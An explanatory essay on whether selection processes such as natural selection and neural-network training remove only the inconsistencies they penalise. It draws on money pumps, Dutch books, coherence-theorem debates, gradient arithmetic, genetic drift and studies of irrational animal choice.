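# Does selection remove only the incoherences that are penalised during training?

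## What is incoherence, and when does it cost an agent anything?

In decision theory, an agent is coherent when one stable ranking of outcomes and one set of probabilities could have produced all its choices and beliefs. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is incoherent, because no ranking fits all three preferences. Incoherence can make an agent do worse, and selection is any process that keeps or strengthens whatever does well, such as natural selection, market competition or the training of neural networks. It is disputed whether selection tends to make agents coherent in general or removes only the inconsistencies that did some harm in the situations the agents actually met.

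Suppose an agent with the circular preference starts with A and will pay 1 unit for any swap that gets it something it prefers. It pays a trader 1 unit to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent now holds A again and is 3 units poorer. Nothing in its preferences stops a second round, and ten rounds cost 30 units. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes the same cycle with taxis. A traveller pays $50 to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose and $50 to return to Berkeley, and ends up where they started with $150 less. The agent loses money even if it pays for only one swap in the cycle. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a diner pays a cent to change one pizza topping for another, accepts two further changes for free,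 and ends with the original slice and a cent less.

If nobody ever offers a swap between A and C, an agent that starts with C pays 1 unit for B, pays another for A, and stops there. It makes the same trades as an agent that ranks A above B and B above C, so its loss from incoherence is zero. It would still choose C over A if offered both.

### Expected utility, money pumps and Dutch books

In expected utility theory, the standard theory of coherent choice, each outcome has a number called its utility. The value of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. If A has utility 10, B has 4 and getting nothing has 0, then an even chance of A or nothing is worth 5, which is more than a guaranteed B. No such numbers exist for the cyclic chooser, because A's utility would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's, which would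 make A's utility greater than itself.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
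- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of Z into both.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

The cyclic chooser violates transitivity. The round of trades that leaves it worse off is a money pump, which means that the agent finds each trade acceptable, but together the trades guarantee it a loss.

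Violations of independence are harder to spot, and people commit them readily. According to Arbital, most people would take a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, yet would take a 9% chance of $5 million over a 10% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a nine-in-ten chance of nothing mixed into each, so under independence the preference should be the same in both cases. Someone with these preferences can also be money-pumped. Suppose they hold the 10% ticket and pay a cent to exchange it for the 9% ticket. A ten-sided die then settles whether the nine-in-ten chance of nothing comes up. If it does, neither ticket would have won anything, and they have lost the cent. If it does not, the choice is now between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and they pay a second cent to switch back. They therefore end up one or two cents poorer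 than if they had kept the original ticket.

Beliefs can clash in a similar way. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain, and treats each probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 unit if the event happens. It will buy both tickets for a total of 1.2. Exactly one of them pays, so the agent loses 0.2 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives the general condition. A stake *s* on an event priced at *q* returns *s*(1 − *q*) if the event happens and −*sq* if it does not, where *s* is positive for buying and negative for selling. A Dutch book exists when some choice of stakes makes the total return negative in every possible state. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a finite set of stated probabilities is safe from every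 Dutch book if and only if some probability measure could have produced it. Andrews also measures incoherence by the profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, which is 0.1 for the two rain tickets.

An agent can also be incoherent over time, when its present forecast differs from the one it expects to hold after learning more. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that the largest share of the agent's initial wealth a bettor can then extract for certain is *D*/(1 + *D*), where *D* is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any one event. If *D* is 0.25, that share is a fifth.

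These are the most an agent can lose, and it loses that much only if its opponent makes all the right offers. If the only ticket on sale is the one on rain, 0.6 may be a good or bad price for it, but its inconsistency with the other 0.6 costs the agent nothing.

### What exploitability arguments establish

Writers on AI safety have often used these results to argue that advanced agents will maximise expected utility. They reason that advanced agents will not throw away things they value, and that agents that never do so must be maximising expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, traces the second claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro and argues that no theorem supports it.

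A strategy is dominated when another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The larger argument needs a theorem showing that every agent who fails to maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it links undominated policies to expected utility maximisation, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

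Thornley's main criticism concerns completeness, the axiom that rules out preferential gaps. For example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. This is a preferential gap rather than indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg with the dollar. Someone could try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the album for the egg and the dollar, then the egg alone for the album. An agent that accepts both swaps loses a dollar, though it had no objection to either. But its preferences don't force it to make the second swap. It can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness and never goes against the agent's preferences, provided that its strict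 preferences are transitive and that it can foresee the coming trades and reason backwards from them. This also creates a problem for the other axioms, because Johan Gustafsson assumes completeness when he argues for them in his 2022 book, which contains the most careful money pumps in the literature.

An agent can violate continuity by refusing to accept any chance of C, however small, for the sake of A. Such an agent will pay a cent to remove a one-in-ten risk of C, and the same cent to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Although this looks odd, the agent gets something it wants for its cent, and no guaranteed loss follows. Andrews also points out that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options, so no finite record of choices could show that an agent had violated continuity.

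Critics answered that the theorems still connect avoidable loss with properties anyone would call coherence. The sharpest version of this reply came from the AI researcher Rohin Shah. As Thornley later summarised it, the complete class theorem gives the result people wanted if the words "if an agent has complete and transitive preferences" are added, so leaving them out was harmless. Thornley agrees that the theorem gives this result with the added condition, but denies that leaving it out was harmless, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument was meant to prove.

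Thornley seems to be right about the logic, but this matters less here than the post's title suggests. For a cycle of strict preferences, a pair of clashing probabilities and the reversal over lottery tickets, there is still in each case a definite series of offers that will leave an agent worse off, at least if it takes the offers as they come. We can no longer infer, however, that an agent must lose something somewhere merely because it does not maximise expected utility. Some agents with incomplete preferences lose nothing, so selection has no loss to act on.

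One critic raised the possibility of an extremely powerful AI that satisfies the axioms except on one tiny matter that will never come up. Thornley rightly replied that this was a separate objection from the one in the post. An agent with preferential gaps and a suitable policy is safe from completeness pumps in every environment, whereas the cyclic chooser is safe only as long as nobody offers it C for A. An exploitability argument can establish that a ruinous series of offers exists, but how often anyone makes those offers depends on the agent's environment and can't be derived from a theorem about preferences.

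### Why the description of outcomes has to stay fixed

A more basic worry is that no behaviour need count as incoherent. An observer could describe the agent that paid 3 units to come back to A as having ended up with "A after a tour through C and B", and suppose that it values this more highly than "A, having stayed put" with the 3 units still in hand. Under that description, its preferences are not circular. The same move works for any behaviour. If we assign utility 1 to whatever action the agent takes at each point in its history and 0 to every alternative, the agent is a perfect maximiser, even if all it does is twitch. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary by a research group that studies the future of AI, accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and credits the point to Shah.

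Katja Grace, the summary's main author, argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence is a relation between what an agent does and the preferences and beliefs it really has. Grace therefore did not conclude that coherence is an empty notion, since an observer's ability to rationalise some behaviour as coherent does not make it so. Grace adds that a consideration can make some behaviours likelier than others without excluding any. In the comments on the essay, Richard Ngo replied that nobody can yet say what those inner preferences are without referring to behaviour. Ngo compared utility to a game character's health points, which are well defined in the game but of little use to someone designing an artificial liver.

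Ngo's objection is serious for anyone trying to infer an agent's real preferences, but a question about selection largely avoids it. Calling an agent incoherent requires a description of outcomes that stays fixed from one choice to the next, and a selection process provides one through whatever raises or lowers the score. A firm that ends the day with the same stock and 3 units less cash has made a loss, and an observer's ability to explain this as a love of trading doesn't affect whether the firm survives.

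Once the description is fixed, an agent's choices can be incoherent. Suppose a shopper has 8 units to spend and always prefers more fruit to less. When apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, the shopper buys four apples, though four pears would cost only 4. When the prices are swapped, the shopper buys four pears, though four apples would cost only 4. The shopper has rejected each bundle when it was the cheaper one, and no utility function over apples and pears that rises with the amount of fruit can fit both purchases. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which Andrews uses to propose tests for AI systems, shows that a set of purchases fits some such function if and only if it contains no conflict of this kind, either directly or through a chain of purchases. The purchases could still be made consistent by letting the shopper's tastes depend on the date. Andrews similarly suggests fixing who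 is choosing, by giving a language model one role and testing its consistency within that role, since it is unclear that answers from two different roles ought to agree.

### Wrong goals and wrong beliefs

An agent can fail because it is incoherent, because it has the wrong goal, or because it has a false belief. A climate control system in a house whose owners want 20 degrees could fail in each of these ways. It is incoherent if the heater runs whenever the room is below 22 and the cooler runs whenever it is above 20, because at 21 degrees both are on and each undoes the other's work. In a winter when the owners have unplugged the cooler, this incoherence does them no harm. If the heater and cooler instead work together to hold the room at 25 because someone set the dial to 25, the system is coherent but has the wrong goal. If the dial is at 20 but the thermometer reads 5 degrees low, the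 room again sits at 25, this time because of something like a false belief.

Andrews makes the same point about AI models. A model that satisfies every axiom behaves as though it had a definite prior and a definite utility function, "but both could be terrible". An animal or a trained network that does badly in conditions it never met during selection may be consistently pursuing something that used to go along with success and no longer does. Poor performance in a new setting is therefore weak evidence of incoherence. Better evidence would be choices that conflict with one another when the description of outcomes is held fixed.

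The faulty thermometer is a problem of correspondence, which is how well beliefs match the facts or how well choices achieve success. An agent can do well on coherence and badly on correspondence, or the reverse. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.6. A forecaster who says 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain is coherent and immune to Dutch books, but badly wrong about both. The agent from the earlier example, with 0.6 on each, is exactly right about rain and off by 0.2 about its absence. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* likewise cautions that a sure loss reveals a conflict within a procedure's valuations but does not imply that any of its forecasts is inaccurate. In a market that sold only rain tickets, the incoherent forecaster would do better than the coherent one. Selection acts on success, so it affects coherence only where incoherence reduces success.

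### Three strengths of the thesis

The view that selection removes only the incoherences it penalises can mean at least three things, and they need different amounts of support.

The most modest claim is that the pressure against an incoherence is proportional to the average loss it causes in the situations that occur, which is the loss on each occasion multiplied by how often those occasions arise. If the cyclic chooser completes a round every ten days, it loses 0.3 units a day on average; if it completes one every ten thousand days, it loses 0.0003. AI Impacts takes a similar view of agents that might reform themselves. Such agents have some incentive to become more coherent, but they will change only if, among other things, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority, and the incentive may often be too weak to matter.

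A stronger claim is that an unpenalised incoherence is under no pressure at all. This follows from proportionality, since an occasion that never arises contributes no penalty. Even people who expect optimisation to produce coherent agents can accept this claim. Arbital argues that strong and general optimisation should eliminate any incoherence that is damaging and easy to detect, but allows a possible loophole for harmless incoherences, which aren't worth even a tiny amount of computing power to remove. Avoiding exploitation has drawbacks as well as benefits, which can only widen the loophole.

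An incoherence that training does not penalise may still disappear, because a change selected for some other reason may remove it. Suppose an agent starts with haphazard preferences, including C over A, and is trained only to choose A over B and B over C. If it keeps a separate answer for each pair, training will correct those two answers and leave C over A as it was, so its preferences will form a cycle. But suppose training gets the two answers right by building a single score for each item, and the agent comes to choose whichever item scores highest. Then A scores above B and B above C, so A scores above C, and the cycle is gone although it was never penalised. The boldest claim, that unpenalised incoherences persist, therefore needs the further premise that repairs do not spread from the penalised cases to the others. Whether they spread depends on how the agent arrives at its choices,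 and the axioms constrain only the choices themselves.

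## Why would selection leave an unpunished inconsistency in place?

The argument for expecting leftover inconsistencies has four premises.

1. A selection process changes an agent only through differences in score, and only situations that actually occur produce a score.
2. An inconsistency lowers the score only if some situation brings the clashing choices or beliefs into play and the clash costs something there.
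3. For some inconsistencies this never happens, or happens so rarely that the average loss is minute.
4. Nothing else removes these inconsistencies. Repairs elsewhere in the agent do not spread to them, and neither the agent nor its makers go looking for them.

If all four premises hold, the inconsistencies survive selection and can surface when the situations change. Premise 2 is close to a definition, and premise 3 seems safe to assume for any agent that could face far more situations than it has faced. Most of the dispute is about premise 4. Premise 1 needs explaining because it works differently in gradient descent and in natural selection.

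### A situation that training never includes

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers. Write *θ* for the whole list and *ℓ*(*θ*, *x*) for the loss in situation *x*, a number that is larger the worse the network does there. If situation *x* makes up a fraction *p*(*x*) of training, the quantity that gradient descent reduces is

*L*(*θ*) = Σ *p*(*x*) *ℓ*(*θ*, *x*),

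where the sum runs over all situations. The gradient of *L*, written ∇*L*, lists how steeply *L* rises as each weight increases, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the downhill direction. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so

∇*L*(*θ*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ∇*ℓ*(*θ*, *x*).

A situation that never occurs in training has *p*(*x*) = 0, so its slope is multiplied by zero and adds nothing to the total slope, however badly the network would do there. If training never offers a choice between C and A, that choice can't correct a preference for C over A, even if acting on the preference would be ruinous.

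The network's behaviour in the missing situation can still change as a side effect. Call the missing situation *z*. One training step of size *η* changes the loss the network would have in *z* by approximately

−*η* Σ *p*(*x*) ∇*ℓ*(*θ*, *x*) · ∇*ℓ*(*θ*, *z*).

The dot means multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the results. A weight that matters only in *z* has a slope of zero in every situation that occurs, so it contributes nothing and stays unchanged. A weight that matters in both *x* and *z* does contribute. If its slopes are 3 in *x* and 2 in *z*, a step that improves behaviour in *x* also improves it in *z*, but if they are 3 and −2, the same step makes behaviour in *z* worse. Shared weights can therefore create an inconsistency as well as remove one, and finding out how often they do either requires experiments on learners that share weights across comparisons.

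Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights towards zero whatever situations the agent faces. Weight decay would gradually erase a separately stored preference for C over A, but it would not create a preference for A over C. The agent would end up indifferent between A and C while still choosing A over B and B over C, which is also incoherent.

Gradient descent still corrects behaviour in rare situations, but more slowly, so whether a situation is too rare to matter depends on how long training lasts. Suppose a network handles a situation with its own separate weights, and the situation makes up one ten-thousandth of training. Exact gradient descent then needs 10,000 times as many steps to correct the behaviour as it would if the situation were the only one. In practice, training draws examples at random, so a run of 1,000 examples has about a 90% chance of never including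 this situation, while a run of a million will include it about 100 times.

When an agent learns from the results of its own actions, its behaviour also affects *p*(*x*). An agent that learns early on to avoid traders will be offered few trades, and that alone will leave any cycle in its preferences uncorrected.

### Small penalties and chance

In evolution, chance can outweigh a small penalty. Suppose some animals inherit a flaw in how they choose, and in a fraction *p* of lives it reduces the number of offspring by a fraction *c*. On average, carriers then leave a fraction *s* = *pc* fewer offspring than other animals. If one life in 10,000 includes the situation that exposes the flaw, and the flaw then reduces offspring by a tenth, *s* is 1/10,000 × 0.1, or 0.00001.

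Luck also affects which animals reproduce, so how common a gene variant is changes randomly from one generation to the next. This is called genetic drift. According to *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post on natural selection and agency, if a share *q* of the population carries a variant, drift changes that share each generation with a variance of about *q*(1 − *q*)/*N*ₑ. *N*ₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one.

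When half of a population of 10,000 carries the flaw, random drift typically changes that share by half a percentage point in a generation, while selection lowers it by 0.00025 of a point. Selection always acts in the same direction, so its effect adds up, whereas random changes partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of the number of generations. After 10,000 generations, selection would have lowered the share by about 2.5 percentage points, while drift would have moved it by something like 50, enough to spread the flaw to everyone or eliminate it. In a population of a million, drift needs about a million generations to have that effect, which is several times as long as selection needs to eliminate the flaw.

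This is roughly where the biologists' rule of thumb comes from. *GTDrift*, a data resource on genetic drift in organisms whose cells have nuclei, states that a variant behaves as if it were neutral when the absolute value of *N*ₑ times *s* is below 1. For the flaw in the example, the product is 0.1 in the population of 10,000 and 10 in the population of a million. Selection should remove the flaw from the large population and have almost no influence on it in the small one, even though animals in both make the mistake equally often and are harmed equally by it.

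The threshold is gradual. *The protein domains of vertebrate species in which selection is more effective* gives a formula for the long-run share of time in which everybody carries the worse of two variants, assuming that mutation creates the flaw as often as it repairs it. For small *s*, this is 1/(1 + *e*^(*sN*)), where *N* is the population size. Pure chance would give 50%. The share is 47.5% when *sN* is 0.1, 27% when it is 1, and about 0.005% when it is 10. The exact figures depend on the model's conventions, but the fall from nearly half to almost nothing happens within a hundredfold range of population size.

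Some evidence supports the idea that population size matters in this way. *Purifying selection shapes the dynamics of P-element invasion in Drosophila simulans populations* tracked the spread of P-elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome, through laboratory flies. Laboratory populations of this kind have effective sizes of about 200 to 400, so a mutation must reduce fitness by roughly 0.25% to 0.5% before selection can act on it reliably. The study estimated that 27% of new insertions were effectively neutral in these populations and predicted a far smaller proportion in wild populations, which are larger by several orders of magnitude. *Half a Century of Controversy*, a review of the debate over neutral evolution, reports that the DNA sequences that regulate genes stay similar across distantly related rodents but decay quickly in primates, which have smaller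 populations. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* concludes from mathematical models that differences in effective size alone can produce different average traits in populations under identical selection.

Comparisons across very different species give less clear results. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* used the share of genetic variation that alters proteins as a sign of weak selection, and at first found no significant link between that share and population size. The expected link appeared only after the analysis accounted for whether each species reproduces sexually.

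None of these studies is about preferences, but *Fruit of Preterition* applies the noise threshold to incoherence, which it treats as conflict between an agent's parts at the expense of the whole. In its toy model, a selfish variant of a part gains an advantage *s* and harms the whole by *r* times *s*. The variant can spread and persist if *s* is large enough for selection among the parts to favour it, while *rs* is too small for selection among the wholes to remove it. With a million parts, 10,000 wholes and *r* = 2, any *s* between 0.000001 and 0.00005 meets both conditions. The model is speculative, but if it is roughly right, even an incoherence that does some harm in ordinary life can last, as long as the harm stays below the noise threshold.

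### Abilities that organisms rarely use

The calculation *s* = *pc* predicts that the more rarely organisms use a trait, the less well selection will maintain it. Biologists have tested this prediction on genes that are active only in uncommon conditions.

*Dictyostelium discoideum* is a soil amoeba. While food lasts, the amoebae live and divide as single cells. When they starve, they gather into a slug, which turns into a fruiting body where some cells die to form a stalk and others become spores. The amoebae live alone for many generations between gatherings. In *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, de Oliveira, Morales and colleagues (2019) identified 1,650 genes with more than 90% of their activity in the social stage and compared them with other active genes across 67 wild strains. The social genes varied more and carried more presumably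 harmful mutations. In 79 of them, at least one strain had a mutation that cuts the protein short, whereas random gene sets of the same size nearly always gave between 46 and 72. Twelve social genes were partly or wholly missing from at least one strain, compared with an expected range of 2 to 10.

The extra variation in the social genes does not seem to arise because those genes matter less. The variation remained when de Oliveira and colleagues looked only at social genes whose sequence and activity evolution has conserved, and again when they left out the least active ones. Genes that were silent in both stages, and presumably work in some other condition, also showed it. They named the effect the Red King process, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who sleeps through most of the book. Selection on the social genes had weakened but not stopped, since mutations that alter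 their proteins still built up more slowly than mutations that don't. This is expected if selection pressure is proportional to use.

Roberts and Josephs (2023), in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, found a similar pattern in thale cress, a small plant widely used in genetics. They combined 24,101 sets of gene-activity data from 306 published studies, covering over 200 experimental treatments such as drought and cold. They scored each gene from 0, for equal activity under every treatment, to 1, for activity under only one. Genes with higher scores had accumulated more protein-altering changes, both within the species and between it and a close relative, without stronger signs that the changes were beneficial. The link remained after they controlled for the gene's length, its overall activity and the tissue it works in. It is still a correlation, and many other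 factors affect how fast genes evolve.

Evolution also has a counterpart to shared weights, called pleiotropy, in which one gene or component contributes to several traits. Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, simulated populations of 1,000 organisms that went fifty generations without using one of their two possible forms. The unused form's fitness fell rapidly when it had its own separate components. It fell more slowly when the two forms shared components, and slowest when they shared them heavily. In their equations, selection on a component of a wholly unused form is proportional to (1 − *r*)², where *r* is the proportion of the component's work that belongs to that form. A component that serves only the unused form (*r* = 1) is therefore under no selection, and one that serves both forms equally (*r* = 0.5) is under a quarter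 of full-strength selection.

When Wang and DuBose also let the degree of sharing evolve, sharing between the two forms readily broke down and the unused form decayed faster.

These results are about genes losing their function rather than conflicting choices, so they support the argument by analogy. They still suggest that an untested preference is most likely to escape selection when the mechanism that produces it, in an animal or a network, does little else.

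### Errors that are frequent and errors that matter

Frequency and cost count equally in the product *pc*, so a catastrophic error in one life in 10,000 can carry the same weight as a trivial error in every life. Bullock and Todd's *Made to Measure* (1999) illustrates this with two professors who advise students on which of two job offers to take. Across all possible pairs of universities, one professor is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. A student may do better to ask the less accurate professor, because the more accurate one may be wrong about the pairs that come up most often or matter most.

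Suppose there are ten possible pairs. Two of them account for a quarter of the questions each, and the other eight share the remaining half equally. If the 80% professor is wrong about the two common pairs, half of the advice students receive from that professor is wrong. If the 70% professor is wrong about three of the uncommon pairs, only about 19% of that professor's advice is wrong. Differences in importance can have the same effect. Suppose instead that all ten pairs come up equally often, but a mistake does 10 units of harm on two of them and 1 unit on the rest. A professor who is wrong about the two important pairs does an average of 2 units of harm per question, while one who is wrong about three unimportant pairs does 0.3.

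Bullock and Todd argue that selection acts on an animal's behaviour, not on the reasoning behind it. A peahen who mistakes a poor mate for a good one makes a long and demanding investment, whereas one who turns down a good mate probably loses less. In species where both sexes are choosy, a female's judgement of a male who rejects her may make no difference. They conclude that irrational reasoning need not make an animal's behaviour less successful, and that coherence is at most a by-product of being well designed for something else.

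If an animal or a program has limited capacity, selection may favour a mechanism that makes errors in rare and unimportant cases over one that doesn't, provided the first does better in the cases that matter. An experimenter who weighted every possible question equally would then rate the favoured mechanism as the worse of the two.

### What coherence costs

So far we have assumed that removing an inconsistency does not harm performance in training. If it does, selection should also leave in place inconsistencies that harm performance less than their removal would.

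Removing an incoherence brings smaller benefits than the money pump examples suggest. To run a money pump against an agent, someone has to know its preferences, want to exploit them and be able to supply the goods. Someone without rare minerals, for example, can't exploit an agent's circular preferences over them. Coherence also doesn't protect an agent from the usual ways of taking advantage of people. A perfect maximiser of expected utility could still lose money to fraud, which works through false information, to extortion, which works through threats, or to a skilled investor who knows more than it does.

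Making a system more consistent takes effort that could improve it in other ways. For example, a trading system whose preferences form a harmless cycle may gain more from a better model of the market than from removing the cycle.

Full coherence also requires a great deal of computation. An agent that describes the world with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states to weigh, and with 50 facts it has about 10¹⁵. No known method maximises expected utility over such detailed descriptions quickly in every case. Even if the agent only acts as if it had done the sums, something in it must still produce the right answers. The agent can use a coarser description or an approximation, but then it loses detail or accepts some errors. Arbital gives an example of such an error. Someone asks an agent how likely a mathematical statement A is, and then how likely it is that A and B are both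 true, where B is a useful step towards proving A. Thinking about B makes the agent more confident of A, so it may give the pair a higher probability than it gave A alone, even though the pair cannot be more likely than A.

Successful organisations tolerate inconsistency too. Many company boards decide by majority vote. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and a third ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. Boards keep this procedure despite strong commercial pressure, presumably because such cycles seldom do damage or because voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

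Together, these advantages and disadvantages favour coherence in some situations only. An advanced AI might behave like an expected utility maximiser in the situations it is likely to meet, or in those where someone could exploit it, and not elsewhere. For an AI that deals mostly with humans, that might mean immunity to every trick that humans can carry out. Arbital's exception for incoherences that aren't worth the computing power to remove is similar. The disagreement is about the remaining situations. The argument for partial coherence assumes that coherence in each of them takes extra resources, which may be false of an agent that chooses by giving each item a single score.

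### A fast agent against a flawless one

Selection can favour an agent whose inconsistency does visible harm if the agent also has an advantage. A reader's comment on *Agency and Coherence*, a post about selection for coherent behaviour, gives an example. One agent never errs and takes 1 unit of time per step. Another takes 0.99 units per step but acts incoherently on 1% of its steps. According to the comment, the faster agent wins on average in any task of up to 68 steps.

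In this contest, the first agent to finish without an error takes everything. The slightly incoherent agent is faster and always finishes sooner, so it wins exactly when all its steps are sound. The chance of that is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps, which is about 0.505 for 68 steps and just below a half for 69. The slightly incoherent agent is therefore more likely than not to win races of up to 68 steps.

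The result depends heavily on that definition. Suppose instead that the two agents repeat the same task all day, that an error spoils the whole attempt, and that nobody notices until the end. The relevant measure is then the number of correct completions per hour. The faster agent breaks even on one-step tasks and falls behind on longer ones. On 68-step tasks, it correctly completes about half as many as the flawless agent. Whether 1% more speed makes up for a 1% error rate depends on what the selection process rewards.

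The comment adds that the calculation stops applying once there are coherent agents that can exploit incoherent ones, a difference the post also emphasises. In an environment without other agents, an incoherent agent falls into traps only by chance, whereas competitors can set them on purpose. This raises *p*, the frequency of situations in which the inconsistency harms the agent.

### Grace's reply: a weak force is still a force

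Grace accepts much of this but still thinks coherence arguments tell us something about advanced AI. In the version of the essay crossposted from AI Impacts, Grace's reconstruction of the standard argument includes the concession that an incoherent agent does worse only in some situations, "though they may not arise".

An incentive towards coherence can still make coherence more likely, and Grace lists three ways this could happen. An agent may have reason to reform its own preferences. The process that produces the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may favour more coherent versions. Coherent agents may also have an advantage when competing with incoherent ones.

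Grace's example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than the original price, for morning classes they can't attend. If the program cares about both money and good memberships but weighs them differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change. So do its makers and its user, since they would all rather save the extra dollar.

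Grace does not claim to know how strong the force is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices over lottery tickets that Arbital describes, so the force has not been strong enough to remove them in hundreds of thousands of years. Grace is cautious about extending this to machines, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans that long, and because the strength of the force depends on how much effort reform takes, which depends on the mechanisms available for it. Humans may also have been under some pressure to appear incoherent, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

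The reply bears mainly on premise 4. It does not refute the first three premises, because a weak force may still fail to overcome drift or to make a difference before training ends. Selection by an outside process and competition between agents both require a situation that penalises the inconsistency to arise, or at least to be likely enough for a designer to test for it. Self-repair does not require this, because an agent that can examine its own preferences could find the cycle among A, B and C before anyone offers it a trade.

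## What do animals and people show outside the conditions they evolved in?

Wild rufous hummingbirds choosing between two flowers prefer the one whose nectar varies less. When there are three flowers, they prefer the one with intermediate variation, so the extra flower reverses their ranking of the other two. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (Huneman and Martens, 2017) discusses this finding alongside studies of irrational choice in honeybees, starlings and amoebas.

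If selection leaves in place inconsistencies that don't reduce fitness, experiments like this one are a good place to look for them, because they often put animals in situations their ancestors rarely or never met. But an odd choice in a new situation can arise in at least three ways, and only one directly supports the thesis.

- Leftover inconsistency: the animal's choices really do conflict, but the conflict was harmless in ancestral conditions, so selection never removed it.
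- Outdated target: the choices fit together, but the animal is pursuing something that no longer goes along with success.
- Adaptive reversal: the choices look inconsistent, but in natural conditions they bring in more food or offspring than a fixed ranking of the options would.

An outdated target shows that selection can leave an animal with the wrong goal, which nobody disputes. An adaptive reversal is not a fault, so there is nothing for selection to correct. Many of the best-known examples are hard to classify because the same odd choice can fit more than one of these descriptions.

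### A consistent taste for the wrong thing

People's fondness for sugar is the usual example of an outdated target. When sweet foods were scarce, a strong liking for them led people to ripe fruit and the energy in it. Where sugar is cheap, the same liking leads to tooth decay and obesity. Yet someone who always takes cake over fruit, fruit over bread and cake over bread has a consistent ranking of foods, so no series of swaps will leave them worse off by their own standards, however bad the diet is for them.

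Biologists call this kind of failure evolutionary mismatch. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, defines it as a change in the environment that leaves a trait less able, or unable, to produce the effect for which selection favoured it. This can happen in four ways. The trait may fail to develop, as when thalidomide in the womb stunts a child's arms. It may develop but no longer work, as when pollution killed the lichen on English trees and left pale moths visible against dark bark. An animal may also misread its surroundings, or it may read them correctly and respond in a way that no longer helps. The taste for sugar seems to belong in this last group, since the tongue still detects sugar accurately. None of the four requires a conflict among an animal's choices. Mismatch also need not harm the animal. A mouse is better off where there are no cats, even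 though its means of escaping from them are useless there.

A preference that looks much stranger than a sweet tooth can also be an outdated target. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015), Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik gave starlings a choice between two options that sometimes led to food after a delay. One option gave food less often but signalled straight away whether food was coming. The birds strongly preferred it, even though they couldn't use the information and got less food as a result. The signal did not have this effect when it came only just before the outcome. In the wild, a predator that learns early that its prey will escape can give up the chase and start another. In the study's foraging analysis, the same preference would maximise food intake if the birds could use the information. The starlings seem to place a steady value on early information, even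 in the experiment, where it is useless to them.

### Networks that learned the pattern

In another common experiment, a light flashes on the left in two-thirds of trials and on the right in the rest, in random order, and people try to predict the next flash. Someone who always says left will be correct 67% of the time, and no strategy does better. Most adults instead say left about two-thirds of the time, which psychologists call probability matching. This makes them correct in only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 of trials, or 56%. Rats, monkeys, pigeons and fish tend to stick to the more common side, so they outperform people.

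Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, simulated how selection could produce this result. Their artificial animals, or animats, each had a small neural network with four or eight hidden nodes, the units between input and output. An animat had to predict each digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, and its only input was whether its last prediction had been right. Each sequence was 2,916 digits long and repeated a single string, as in 101101101. The strings had 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 or 729 digits, and two-thirds of the digits in each string were 1s.

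Feher da Silva and Baldo ran 144 simulations of 100 animats each, twelve for each combination of string length and network size. An animat's genes set the initial strength of its network's connections and how these changed with experience. Animats that made more correct predictions were more likely to become parents, and each offspring inherited a mixture of two parents' genes, with small random changes. After 1,000 generations, the last animats faced a new task in which the same digits came in shuffled order.

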